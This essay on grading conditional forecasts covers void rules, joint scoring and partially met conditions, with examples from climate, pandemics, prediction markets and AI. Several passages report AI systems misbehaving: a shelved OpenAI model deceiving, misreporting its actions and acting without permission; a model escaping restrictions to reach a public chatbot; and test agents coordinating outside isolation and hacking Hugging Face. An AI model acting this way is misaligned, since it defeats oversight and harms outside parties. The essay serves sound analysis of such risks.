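The forecasters discussed so far care only about their scores. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who also care what the decision-maker does. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and otherwise rent a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If a booking is worth $50 to the forecaster, the mayor can offset that interest by paying an extra $50 whenever the ceremony is in the park, on top of an ordinary payment for accuracy. The mayor has to know what the booking is worth, but Boutilier also works out how much the forecaster can gain by lying when the mayor knows it only roughly.

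A mayor who moves a ceremony indoors because of a rain forecast can still check whether it rained. But if an AI developer heeds a warning and doesn't release a model, nobody learns what the release would have done.

Suppose a tester believes that a model has a 30% chance of causing serious harm if the developer releases it and a 2% chance if not, and that the developer will shelve the model if the first figure is 50% or more. If the tester honestly reports 30%, the developer releases the model and the tester's expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If the tester reports 50% instead, the developer shelves the model and the grader scores only the 2% forecast, for an expected penalty of about 0.02. Exaggerating therefore improves the tester's expected score, even if the tester doesn't care whether the developer releases the model. A tester who understates a danger to get a model released is still scored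 on what happens after the release, so the void rule penalizes false alarms less than false reassurance.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also continued tasks without asking permission and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*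 describes this as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

The forecast here is invented, because none of these reports quotes anyone's probability of harm. Suppose a tester writes in early September that if OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra by 31 October, there is a 0.7 probability that someone will publicly document serious damage from an unauthorized action by the model before May 2027. The forecast stays open until the end of October, but the reports of 28 and 29 September mention no new release date. If OpenAI keeps to its decision, the forecast will be void.

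The conditional wording protects the tester from a penalty if OpenAI shelves the model because of the warning. Someone who predicted the same damage at 0.7 without mentioning a release would probably get a Brier score of 0.49 in that case.

A shelved model can still do damage inside the company, so the tester's if-not forecast shouldn't be zero. Mint describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to be offline during training. If GPT-6.1 Astra caused serious damage in a similar way, Y would have happened without X, and the 0.7 forecast still couldn't be scored.

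The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's own test results, and OpenAI might have made it without any outside warning, so the tester may deserve little credit. Anyone who had criticized the model could claim that OpenAI had listened to them. To support that claim, the tester would need a dated warning and evidence that the warning changed OpenAI's mind.

The decision also doesn't show that 0.7 was accurate. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A developer with a high bar might shelve a model over a 15% chance of serious harm, so the decision is consistent with a forecast of 0.15 as well as 0.7.

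### A useful warning and an accurate one

A warning is valuable if it leads to a better decision, even if it is inaccurate. Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of 10 and serious harm would cause a loss of 100. If h is the true chance of harm, a warning that stops the release has a value of 100h − 10, which is positive when h is above 10%. In the table, the developer believes the warning, shelves the model if the stated chance is above 10%, and would have released it without the warning.

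| Stated chance of harm | True chance | Brier penalty due to the error | Decision | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | shelve | +10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | shelve | +10 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.42 | shelve | −5 |
| 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.0004 | release | 0 |

The first two warnings are equally valuable, although one of them greatly exaggerates the danger. The last is wrong by only two points, but it fails to stop a release that will lose more than it gains on average. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecast that the grader scored was perfectly accurate, yet the decision-maker was worse off for having listened.

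After a developer shelves a model, nobody can observe h. Internal tests might still show whether h was above 10%, which is all we need to know to judge whether the warning was worth heeding. The same tests might not distinguish an h of 0.2 from one of 0.7, so the forecast's accuracy could remain unknown. The tester can therefore deserve credit for a useful warning, provided that it influenced the decision, but not for the accuracy of the 0.7.

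Graders should keep credit for accuracy separate from credit for influencing the decision, by marking the forecast void and noting next to it what the decision-maker did and why. If they counted every heeded warning as a hit, forecasters could earn points by exaggerating until someone listened. Counting heeded warnings as misses would give forecasters a reason to keep quiet about real dangers. Sealing forecasts until after the decision would prevent forecasters from steering it, but also from warning anyone.

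Warnings can be tested when developers ignore them. Suppose a forecaster gives ten warnings, each putting the chance of harm at 0.7 if developers go ahead, and they go ahead in three cases. If the forecaster is right, about two of the three should end in harm. This test is probably unfair to the forecaster, because developers are more likely to ignore a warning when they have their own evidence that the danger is small. The three ignored warnings are therefore likely to come true less often than the seven heeded ones would have.

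## Scoring the signpost and the outcome together

When neither X nor Y happens, the void rule leaves A and B tied, even though A gave X a probability of 0.6 and B gave it 0.1. A grader can use that difference by asking for a joint forecast, which gives a probability to each of the four combinations of X or not X with Y or not Y. Forecasters need to state only P(X), the probability of Y if X happens and the probability of Y if it doesn't, and the grader can calculate all four from these. For example, A's probability that both X and Y happen is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

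### How the log score splits

The log score of a joint forecast is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the combination that happened. If both X and Y happen, that is

ln P(X and Y) = ln [P(X) × P(Y if X)] = ln P(X) + ln P(Y if X)

The other three combinations split in the same way, so in every ending

joint log score = log score for X + log score for the branch that happened

The second term is the score a pair of conditional forecasts gets under the void rule. Joint scoring therefore keeps the void rule and also scores the signpost forecast.

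| Ending | A's probability | A's log score | B's probability | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.54 | −0.62 | 0.09 | −2.41 |
| X without Y | 0.06 | −2.81 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Y without X | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.18 | −1.71 |
| Neither | 0.32 | −1.14 | 0.72 | −0.33 |

When neither event happens, A scores ln 0.4 + ln 0.8 = −1.14 and B scores ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. B's lead of 0.81 comes entirely from the forecasts of X, because A and B gave Y the same probabilities with and without X. B would have the same lead if Y happened without X, and A would lead by 1.79 if X happened, whether or not Y followed.

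One failed signpost is only modest evidence for B. B gave the actual ending 2.25 times the probability that A gave it, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour B by nine to four. A's joint score of −1.14 is also close to the −1.07 that A would average if A's probabilities were right.

The 0.9 that A and B share is still untested, and a different figure would not have changed either score. Joint scoring penalizes forecasters for overstating the chance of X, but it doesn't restrain B, who said from the start that X was unlikely.

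Joint scoring also gives B no stronger reason to think carefully about the if branch. With P(X) at 0.1, someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.9 on that branch expects to lose 0.031, the same as under the void rule. Someone who believes P(X) is 0.1 and reports 0.3 expects to lose 0.116, almost four times as much for a smaller error. When most conditions are unlikely, a total over many joint forecasts will mainly rank people by how well they predict signposts. A grader should therefore publish the two parts of the score separately.

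### Why the quadratic score gives a different answer

The quadratic score is 2p minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities, where p is the probability given to what happened. Higher scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, the quadratic score equals one minus twice the Brier score, so the two rank forecasts identically. On a joint forecast, the quadratic score has an odd side effect.

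If neither event happens, A's quadratic score is

2 × 0.32 − (0.54² + 0.06² + 0.08² + 0.32²) = 0.64 − 0.404 = 0.236

Another forecaster agrees with A about everything except the chance of Y if X occurs, and puts that at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The 0.6 for X then splits into 0.30 and 0.30, and the quadratic score is 0.64 − 0.289 = 0.351. This puts the more cautious forecaster 0.115 ahead of A, although nothing in 2027 or 2028 showed whether 0.5 or 0.9 was the better forecast. The log score gives both of them −1.14.

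A general formula that Boeken and colleagues use shows where the difference comes from. Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose slope φ′ keeps rising. A proper score is then

φ′(p) + the sum, over all possible outcomes, of [φ(pᵢ) − pᵢ × φ′(pᵢ)]

With φ(p) = p², the score becomes 2p minus the sum of the squares, so it still depends on the probabilities of combinations that didn't happen. With φ(p) = p ln p, each term in the sum reduces to −pᵢ. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the sum is −1 whatever the forecaster reports, which cancels the 1 in φ′(p) = ln p + 1. This leaves ln p, which depends only on the probability given to the combination that happened.

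The quadratic score is still proper, because properness depends on the average score over all the endings, weighted by the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose A believes 0.9 but considers reporting 0.5.

| Ending | A's belief | Score for reporting 0.9 | Score for reporting 0.5 | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.54 | 0.676 | 0.311 | +0.365 |
| X without Y | 0.06 | −0.284 | 0.311 | −0.595 |
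| Y without X | 0.08 | −0.244 | −0.129 | −0.115 |
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.236 | 0.351 | −0.115 |

A loses 0.115 by being honest whenever X doesn't occur, but expects to win back more than that when X occurs and Y follows. By A's beliefs, the expected net gain from honesty is 0.115, so A should report 0.9.

This is acceptable if the score exists only to keep forecasters honest. It is misleading in a published record, where readers compare scores after the event and could mistake the gap of 0.115 for evidence about the if branch. The quadratic score also weakens the already weak incentive to report the if branch honestly. Misreporting that branch carries an expected penalty of 2 × P(X)² × error², compared with 2 × P(X) × error² when the grader applies the same score under the void rule. For B, whose P(X) is 0.1, the incentive is ten times weaker.

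A grader who wants to avoid the log score's unlimited penalties can add two Brier scores, one for X and one for the branch that happened. If neither event happens, A gets 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 and B gets 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 (lower is better). Both scores are proper, and neither uses the 0.9.

### What a silent signpost does to the forecast of Y

A's three numbers imply an overall probability of 0.62 for Y. When the end of 2027 passes without an 8-hour horizon, the if branch is dead, and A is left with the if-not forecast of 0.2. Other evidence being equal, A's probability of Y must therefore fall by 42 points on the day X's deadline passes, if A hasn't already lowered it. B's falls by only seven, from 0.27 to 0.2. The general formula is

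fall in P(Y) = P(X) × [P(Y if X) − P(Y if not X)]

which is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B. From then on, A and B should have the same forecast.

A's forecast has to fall if X doesn't occur because it would have risen if X had. A gave X a 0.6 chance of occurring, which would have raised the forecast by 28 points, from 0.62 to 0.9. That left a 0.4 chance of a 42-point fall, to 0.2. The expected rise and the expected fall cancel, since 0.6 × 28 = 0.4 × 42. Forecasters contradict themselves if they say that an 8-hour horizon would be strong evidence of faster research but that its absence by the deadline means nothing, unless they thought X had almost no chance.

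The fall should start well before the deadline, because every month without a published horizon makes X less likely to happen in time. Suppose A and B each spread their probability of X evenly over the twelve months of 2027, and the chance of Y is the same whichever month X happens.

| Months of 2027 without X | A's P(Y) | B's P(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
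| 9 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

More than half of A's fall comes in the second half of the year. A forecaster who finds at midsummer that little has changed may be right, but would be wrong to give the same answer in November.

The qualification "other evidence being equal" matters because A's 0.2 is an average over all the ways X could fail, and Y is more likely after some of them than others. Suppose A's 0.4 for "no X" consists of 0.3 for published horizons that fall short of 8 hours, after which Y has a 0.1 chance, and 0.1 for METR no longer publishing horizons, after which Y has a 0.5 chance. The average is (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.2. If METR then stops publishing, A is right to move to 0.5 rather than 0.2. This explanation is much less convincing if A first thinks of it in January 2028, so a forecaster who foresees such a split should record it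 with the original forecast.

### Comparing announced updates with actual ones

A joint forecast commits the forecaster to a later belief, and a grader can check that belief without waiting to see whether Y happens. In January 2028, the grader asks A for a new probability of Y, without showing A the old figures, and asks what else A has learned since. If A answers 0.45, A has moved 17 of the 42 announced percentage points, or about 40%.

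That isn't proof of stubbornness, because A may have seen a year of other news about AI research. A grader needs many unrelated signposts, since forecasters asked about the same one have all seen the same news. After each signpost fails, other news may push the forecast above or below the announced figure, but if the announcements were sound, the differences should average about zero. If forecasters regularly end up above their announced figures, they are updating too little. The test only measures consistency, so a forecaster can pass it with an if-not forecast that is badly wrong.

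The closest existing test is *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), which asked psychologists how likely it was that published findings reflected a real effect of more than trivial size. A random subset also read how other laboratories planned to repeat the studies, and said what they would believe after each of six possible results. Between a year and eighteen months later, the participants saw the actual results and gave new probabilities, without being reminded of their earlier answers. The analysis covers 1,096 people, and the table shows average probabilities that an effect was real.

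| | Results that should lower belief | Results that should raise belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the results | 63% | 68% |
| Announced in advance | 31% | 70% |
| Actual, after the results | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian calculation | 5% | 97% |

McDiarmid had expected people to change their beliefs less than they had announced they would. They changed them slightly more than announced when the results were disappointing and about ten points more when the results were encouraging. But even the announced changes were too small, at least according to a calculation that combined each person's starting belief with the new data. That calculation assumes that people should trust the replications completely, which not everyone did. Even when participants gave a replication the best available ratings, their final belief averaged 17%, compared with the calculated 4%.

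Laboratory work suggests why announcements can be too small. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and Tentori (2012) found in three experiments that supposing something is true changes people's other beliefs less than learning that it is true, though the two should have the same effect under the standard theory. Aina, Amelio and Brütt start from the same benchmark in *Contingent Belief Updating*. In a 2024 version of the paper, Aina and colleagues report that people treat hypothetical evidence as less informative than real evidence, and that people have more trouble when the possible signals are asymmetric, because the contingencies are harder to compare. That could be a problem for forecasters like B, who must weigh a rise of 63 points if X fires against a fall of seven if it doesn't.

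Tetlock's political experts had the opposite problem. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, changed their beliefs about 59% as much as their earlier odds required. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, changed theirs 19% as much, and in some exercises in the wrong direction. If A updated like an average fox, the forecast of Y would fall from 0.62 to about 0.37 rather than 0.2. If A updated like an average hedgehog, it would fall only to 0.54.

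The two sets of results can be reconciled because the participants were in different situations. McDiarmid's psychologists were mostly judging other people's findings, and someone gave them a summary of the new evidence and asked for a number. Tetlock's experts had made their own predictions and been wrong. A public forecaster whose signpost has just failed is in the same position as Tetlock's experts, and may not notice that the deadline has passed. Graders should expect updates that are too small, and should schedule the check when they record the forecast.

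None of these studies followed forecasters past the deadline of an AI signpost. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed doing so with its questions about human extinction from AI, the first of which resolve around 2030. Researchers could then ask the same participants for new forecasts and compare them with what their old answers implied.

The comparison will be hard to read for unlikely signposts. The experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 17% on average, and their answers imply about 32% if AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, for example by locking large numbers of people out of their bank accounts or preventing them from voting. Suppose an expert with those two figures gives the event a 20% chance. If it doesn't happen, the expert should fall to about 13%:

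(0.17 − 0.2 × 0.32) / 0.8 = 0.13

Seven years of other AI news could easily hide a four-point change, particularly in a survey that only 11 experts and eight superforecasters answered.

### The extra work, and commentators who never give P(X)

Joint forecasts take more effort, but the extra work is small for a single signpost. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the overall probability of the outcome, the probability of the signpost and the probability of the outcome if the signpost occurred. The probability of the outcome if the signpost doesn't occur can be calculated from these three. For A it is (0.62 − 0.54) / 0.4 = 0.2. In the first round, superforecasters spent about a minute on each of 75 questions. In the main survey, the institute asked for about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, or more than four hours in all. Experts were less willing to do this, so the institute let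 them answer only three or six questions.

The work involved in joint scoring becomes a serious objection when signposts interact, because forecasters then have to consider every combination. Four signposts that can each occur or not give 16 combinations, and the institute gave that task only to its superforecasters because it was so laborious. Ten signposts would give 1,024. A grader can avoid this by scoring each signpost with Y separately, but won't learn how the signposts affect each other.

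The institute's forecasters often began by giving "signpost and outcome" a higher probability than the outcome alone, which is impossible. If A had given X a probability of 0.6, Y if X a probability of 0.9, and Y overall a probability of 0.5, the implied if-not forecast would be −0.1. The institute's survey checked for this error and asked people to revise their answers. A better form would also show forecasters the if-not forecast that their answers imply and ask whether they believe it, since that forecast applies if X doesn't occur.

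The other objection is that public commentators rarely say how likely they think X is. Favaro and Clark, for example, write "if this trend holds" without giving a probability that it will. A grader can sometimes work out an upper limit on P(X) from a commentator's other forecasts. The overall probability of Y can't be lower than P(X) × P(Y if X), so a commentator who gives Y a 27% chance overall and a 90% chance if X happens can't consistently give X more than 30%. If the commentator also forecasts Y for the case where X doesn't happen, the grader can calculate P(X) exactly.

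When there is too little to go on to estimate a commentator's P(X), it is fairer to mark it "not stated", leave the score for X blank, and grade only the branch that happened. A commentator who gave only the 0.9 would then have no score when X fails, while A would score −1.14 and B −0.33. If the grader instead gives everyone the same P(X), such as a market price or survey median, everyone gets the same score for X, and the comparison is the same as under the void rule. If the grader uses that figure only for commentators who didn't state their own, those with poor judgement about X can do better by saying nothing.

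## Partial resolution when the condition is nearly met, late or disputed

Joint scoring, like the void rule, needs a yes or no on whether X occurred. Suppose METR's best published horizon at the end of 2027 is 6 hours, or an 8-hour horizon appears in February 2028. A and B could both say their condition failed, but a critic could fairly reply that AI came close enough to meeting it to test their forecasts. Partial resolution is a compromise in which the grader gives the forecast a weight between zero and one.

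### How a condition can fall short

| What happened to X | Example | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The best horizon is 6 hours | How far short is still close |
| Late firing | An 8-hour horizon appears in February 2028 | Whether Y still had time to follow |
| Some clauses only | A developer claims 8 hours, but METR doesn't publish it | Which clauses mattered |
| No measurement | METR stops publishing horizons | Whether X happened unseen |

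The grader needs a scale to measure how near a miss was. Time horizons grow by doubling, so a horizon of 6 hours is about 0.4 doublings short of 8 hours, or less than two months at the four-month doubling time Anthropic describes.

If the condition is met late, the outcome has less time to occur. Suppose an 8-hour horizon appears in February 2028. Research then has ten months to double in speed before Y's deadline. A and B had allowed for at least a year, so their 0.9 was not a forecast for ten months. If they had written Y as "within 18 months of X", the grader could keep the interval A and B had in mind and would only have to decide whether a two-month delay matters.

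When a condition has several clauses, the share of them that came true is a poor guide to the weight. X requires an 8-hour horizon, published by METR, by the end of 2027. If METR publishes a 1-hour horizon in 2027, that meets two of the three clauses but does not test the forecast.

If METR stops publishing horizons, AI systems may have reached 8 hours or fallen far short. A weight of 0.5 would then reflect the grader's doubt about the facts, whereas for a near miss it reflects a judgement about known facts. New evidence can remove the doubt, so the grader should leave the forecast unresolved while such evidence is likely to appear.

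### The weighted rule

The weighted rule multiplies the ordinary score, s(q, y), by a weight w:

score = w × s(q, y)

A weight of one gives the ordinary score and a weight of zero voids the forecast.

The grader might announce, for example, that w rises from 0 at 4 hours to 1 at 8 hours, in proportion to the number of doublings. A 6-hour horizon then has a weight of 0.58. If research doesn't double in speed, A and B each get a Brier score of 0.58 × 0.81 = 0.47.

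The 0.47 is misleading on its own, because a smaller weight always lowers the Brier score and so makes the forecast look better. A published record should divide the sum of the weighted scores by the sum of the weights. For this one forecast, that gives 0.81 again, which is still a bad miss even though the claim counts as only 58% of a test. This average has the small flaw already described for averages over tested claims, but it is much less misleading than the 0.47.

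The rule is safe only if the grader sets w without looking at Y. Suppose the weight is w₁ if Y happens and w₀ if it doesn't, and the forecaster believes that Y has probability c. The report with the best expected Brier score is then

q = c × w₁ / [c × w₁ + (1 − c) × w₀]

which equals c only when the two weights are the same. If a lenient grader uses a weight of 1 after successes and 0.25 after failures, a forecaster who believes 0.6 should report 0.86. Prices rise for the same reason in a conditional market that refunds losing bets more readily than winning ones.

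People create an extreme version of this problem when they judge forecasters only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 observations and compared the best possible forecast with one that added 2.5 to it. The inflated forecast had a higher mean squared error over all the observations (6.96 versus 0.67) but a lower one over the highest 5% (1.61 versus 2.12).

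Grading only the extreme cases gives them a weight of one and every other case a weight of zero. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) credits Gneiting and Ranjan with proving that this weighting makes a proper score improper. Statisticians who care most about extremes now build that emphasis into the scoring rule and apply the rule to every case.

### A bad forecaster rescued by late weights

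Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims of the form "Y if X", each at 0.9, and every condition narrowly fails. Y happens in five of the ten cases. Scoring the claims with any fixed weight would show that the forecaster was much too confident. But if the grader sets each weight after seeing Y, the forecaster can argue that the condition was "essentially met" only in the five cases where Y happened.

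| How the grader sets the weights | Weight if Y happened | Weight if Y did not | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| After seeing Y | 1 | 0.1 | 0.083 |

The average of 0.083 is better than the 0.09 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from claims at 0.9. Each of the ten arguments might sound reasonable, because a 6-hour horizon is both close to 8 hours and short of it.

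The safest method is to publish the scale for w with the forecast. If the forecast has no published scale, a judge can set the weight as soon as X's deadline passes. For A and B, that would be January 2028, which is probably before anyone knows whether research will double in speed.

Even a weight set in this way slightly changes the question. Suppose near misses get a weight of 0.5, and A and B both think Y has a 0.5 chance after one. A gives a near miss a probability of 0.1 and B gives it 0.2. Their best reports are no longer 0.9:

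A: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.87

B: (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.70

B's report drops by 20 points because B thinks a near miss is twice as likely as the condition being met. The grader is rewarding an honest answer to a mix of two questions. It would be better to ask for separate forecasts, one for a horizon of 8 hours or more and one for a horizon between 6 and 8 hours, and score whichever applies at full weight.

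### Outcomes that almost happened

Forecasters ask for the same leniency about outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tested "fuzzy-set adjustments", which narrow the gap between a forecast and the result when an expert argues that the predicted event almost happened or has only been delayed. If the grader counts a near miss as 0.4 instead of 0, a failed forecast of 0.9 gets a Brier score of (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25 instead of 0.81. Hedgehogs could gain more from these adjustments than foxes because they offered such defences more often.

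There is a good case for some adjustment to the scores of near misses. A forecaster who gave a 0.9 chance to a coup that narrowly failed probably understood the country better than one who gave the same chance to a coup that nobody attempted, but both would ordinarily get the same score.

The objection is that the adjustments excuse too much. Experts often say that a failed prediction was almost right, but seldom that a successful one was almost wrong. If the grader counts every event that happens as 1 and every event that doesn't as 0.4, someone who believes an event has a 0.5 chance does best by reporting 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A fair grader would also have to mark down events that barely happened, and would need a measure of closeness that doesn't come from the forecaster. An election margin might work, but it is hard to think of a similar measure for "research nearly doubled in speed".

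### Climate projections that assumed the wrong emissions

Climate scientists correct a forecast for failed assumptions instead of discounting it. A projection of global warming depends on an assumed path of emissions, which a model of the atmosphere can't predict. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that some old models assumed a carbon dioxide level of 450 parts per million in 2020, so their temperature projections would have been wrong even with perfect physics.

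Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), graded 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, against temperatures up to 2017. They used two measures. One was simply warming over time. The other was warming per unit of forcing, where forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre:

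implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. They divided each model's projected warming by the forcing its developers had assumed, and divided observed warming by the best estimates of actual forcing. McKitrick (2020) describes this as factoring a projection into the climate's sensitivity to forcing and the growth of forcing, which depends on social and economic forecasts from outside the climate model.

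Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on warming over time, meaning the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Fourteen were consistent on warming per unit of forcing, as the correction made five more projections consistent and one inconsistent.

The best-known of the five is Scenario B from a 1988 NASA model, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing grew 27% faster than the actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the margin of error. The assumed emissions therefore explain much, but not all, of the error in the warming forecast.

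The correction lowered the skill score of Mitchell's 1970 projection from 0.91 for warming over time to 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The model was too sensitive but left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its two errors roughly cancelled. Across all the projections, the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures. The correction can lower a score as well as raise one, which makes it more believable than Tetlock's adjustments.

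The correction assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, and it breaks down for the 1988 model's Scenario C, in which forcing hardly changed after 2000. RealClimate concedes that it is "not totally obvious" how to correct for forcing. Estimates of the actual forcing are also uncertain, which widens the margin of error and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

A and B can't currently use this method because they gave one probability for an 8-hour horizon and no formula for how it would change at 6 or 12 hours.

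### Pandemic scenarios overtaken by new variants

Epidemic modellers face conditions that hold for a while and then fail. Teams in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under stated assumptions about things such as vaccination and new variants. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertain factors. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, graded the 14 rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022.

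They first dropped every week after an unanticipated variant had reached 50% prevalence nationally, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the actual data on vaccination and variants. If two scenarios were equally plausible, each counted for half. In all, they graded 292 weeks, 173 of which had two plausible scenarios.

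In effect, Howerton and colleagues used the weighted rule with weights of one, a half and zero. They based the weights on vaccination and variants, not on how close the projections came to the actual numbers of cases or deaths. The weights still aren't independent of those numbers, because a surprise variant often brings a surge. The grades therefore measure how well the teams did when no such variant had taken over.

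On average, unanticipated variants emerged 22 weeks into a projection, but in one round Omicron arrived before the hub could publish anything. In the weeks that were scored, the combined projections' 95% ranges were too narrow, containing the true figure only about 79% of the time. The combined projections were still useful. A typical single model's 95% ranges contained the true figure about 41% of the time, and the combined projections beat a simple assumption that case numbers would stay level by 46% on the study's main score.

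The plausible weeks had the best scores in only 24 of 42 comparisons, fewer than expected if wrong assumptions were the main source of error. In the other 18, projections did at least as well under assumptions further from the truth, or in weeks after their assumptions had failed. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. A grader who gives more weight to forecasts whose conditions were nearly met can't assume that those cases are the fairest test.

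Howerton and colleagues also warn that choosing which weeks to score after the results are known could "tip the scales" in favour of scenario projections over ordinary forecasts. A team with four scenarios is graded on the one closest to events, while an ordinary forecaster has only one attempt. They suggest that teams could instead rerun their old models with the assumptions corrected. Someone who forecast AI progress with a written model could do the same, but someone who relied on judgement would already know the result when redoing the forecast.

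### Disputed wording and the Hugging Face attack

Sometimes everyone agrees on what happened but not on whether it meets the criterion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* collects examples from Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that most news organizations wouldn't call a suit, but journalists later began calling it one. The people who vote on Polymarket's disputes changed sides several times before settling on no.

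Kalshi resolved a market on the Oscars audience using the first figure published in the *New York Times*, and kept that result when the newspaper published a higher figure the next day. A similar dispute could arise if METR published a time horizon of 8.1 hours in December 2027 and corrected it to 7.6 in January. Counting forecasts at half weight in such cases would give whoever was losing a reason to dispute the condition, even though it might seem fair.

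The Forecasting Research Institute's "power-seeking behavior warning shot", a signpost from its study of AI risk, is a harder test. It resolves yes if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it shows at least one of seven behaviours. These include hacking, taking over a bank account, manipulating people, interfering with weapons, and evading its developers' attempts to curtail it.

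In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

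| Clause | Status after the attack |
|---|---|
| The developer created the system | Met |
| The system cost at least $5 million to develop | Almost certainly met |
| It displayed at least one of the seven behaviours | Met by the hacking, and arguably by evading controls |
| The developer attempted to disable or destroy it | Disputed |
| The attempt came after the behaviour | Met, if containment counts as an attempt |

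The cost clause is easy to settle. In its note to the question, the institute cites an estimate of $35 million to train AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system, in 2017, though a reader of its shorter summary could take the $5 million for the cost of the shutdown. The behaviour clause seems to be met too. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, so a critic could question whether they hacked "autonomously", but breaking into an outside company was not part of the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That doesn't sound much like a bid for power, but the criterion doesn't mention motives.

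The dispute is about whether containing the agents counts as disabling an AI system. If OpenAI ended the agents' runs for good, it arguably disabled them. But "system" could also mean the underlying model, which OpenAI neither disabled nor destroyed. An expert's original phrase to the institute, "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system", fits the second reading slightly better.

Because the shutdown separates this signpost from an ordinary security incident, a grader shouldn't simply count clauses, which would give a weight of about 0.8. The forecast also runs until 2050, so nobody needs a partial resolution yet. The grader should record the incident as a disputed near miss and leave the question open, since a clearer case may settle it.

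Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* uses nearly the same wording but requires credible sources to report the attempt. That avoids the problem of secret shutdowns but doesn't clarify what "disable" means. The definition matters because Manifold's price for human extinction from AI was 32 points higher with such a shutdown than without one. It would be odd for anyone's estimate to rise that much because of a legalistic reading of "disable".

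### Forecasts that assume progress at full speed

The AI Futures Project made its 2026 forecasts conditional on AI progress as fast as is technically feasible. Developers then slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment and a hold on the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in September OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models.

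Read literally, the condition has failed. It had probably failed even before the pauses, because developers always work within limits of money, staff and law. A grader who insisted on that reading would void all the forecasts, whatever happened.

The COVID-19 method is a better starting point. Forecasts with dates before the August pauses should get full weight, because the pauses can't have affected them. For later dates, the grader can borrow from the climate method and measure progress per month of unpaused work. For example, a forecast might imply three doublings of the task horizon in twelve months, when 2.5 actually occur.

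| Work lost to pauses | Doublings per working month | Shortfall from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.208 | 17% |
| A quarter of a month | 0.213 | 15% |
| One month | 0.227 | 9% |

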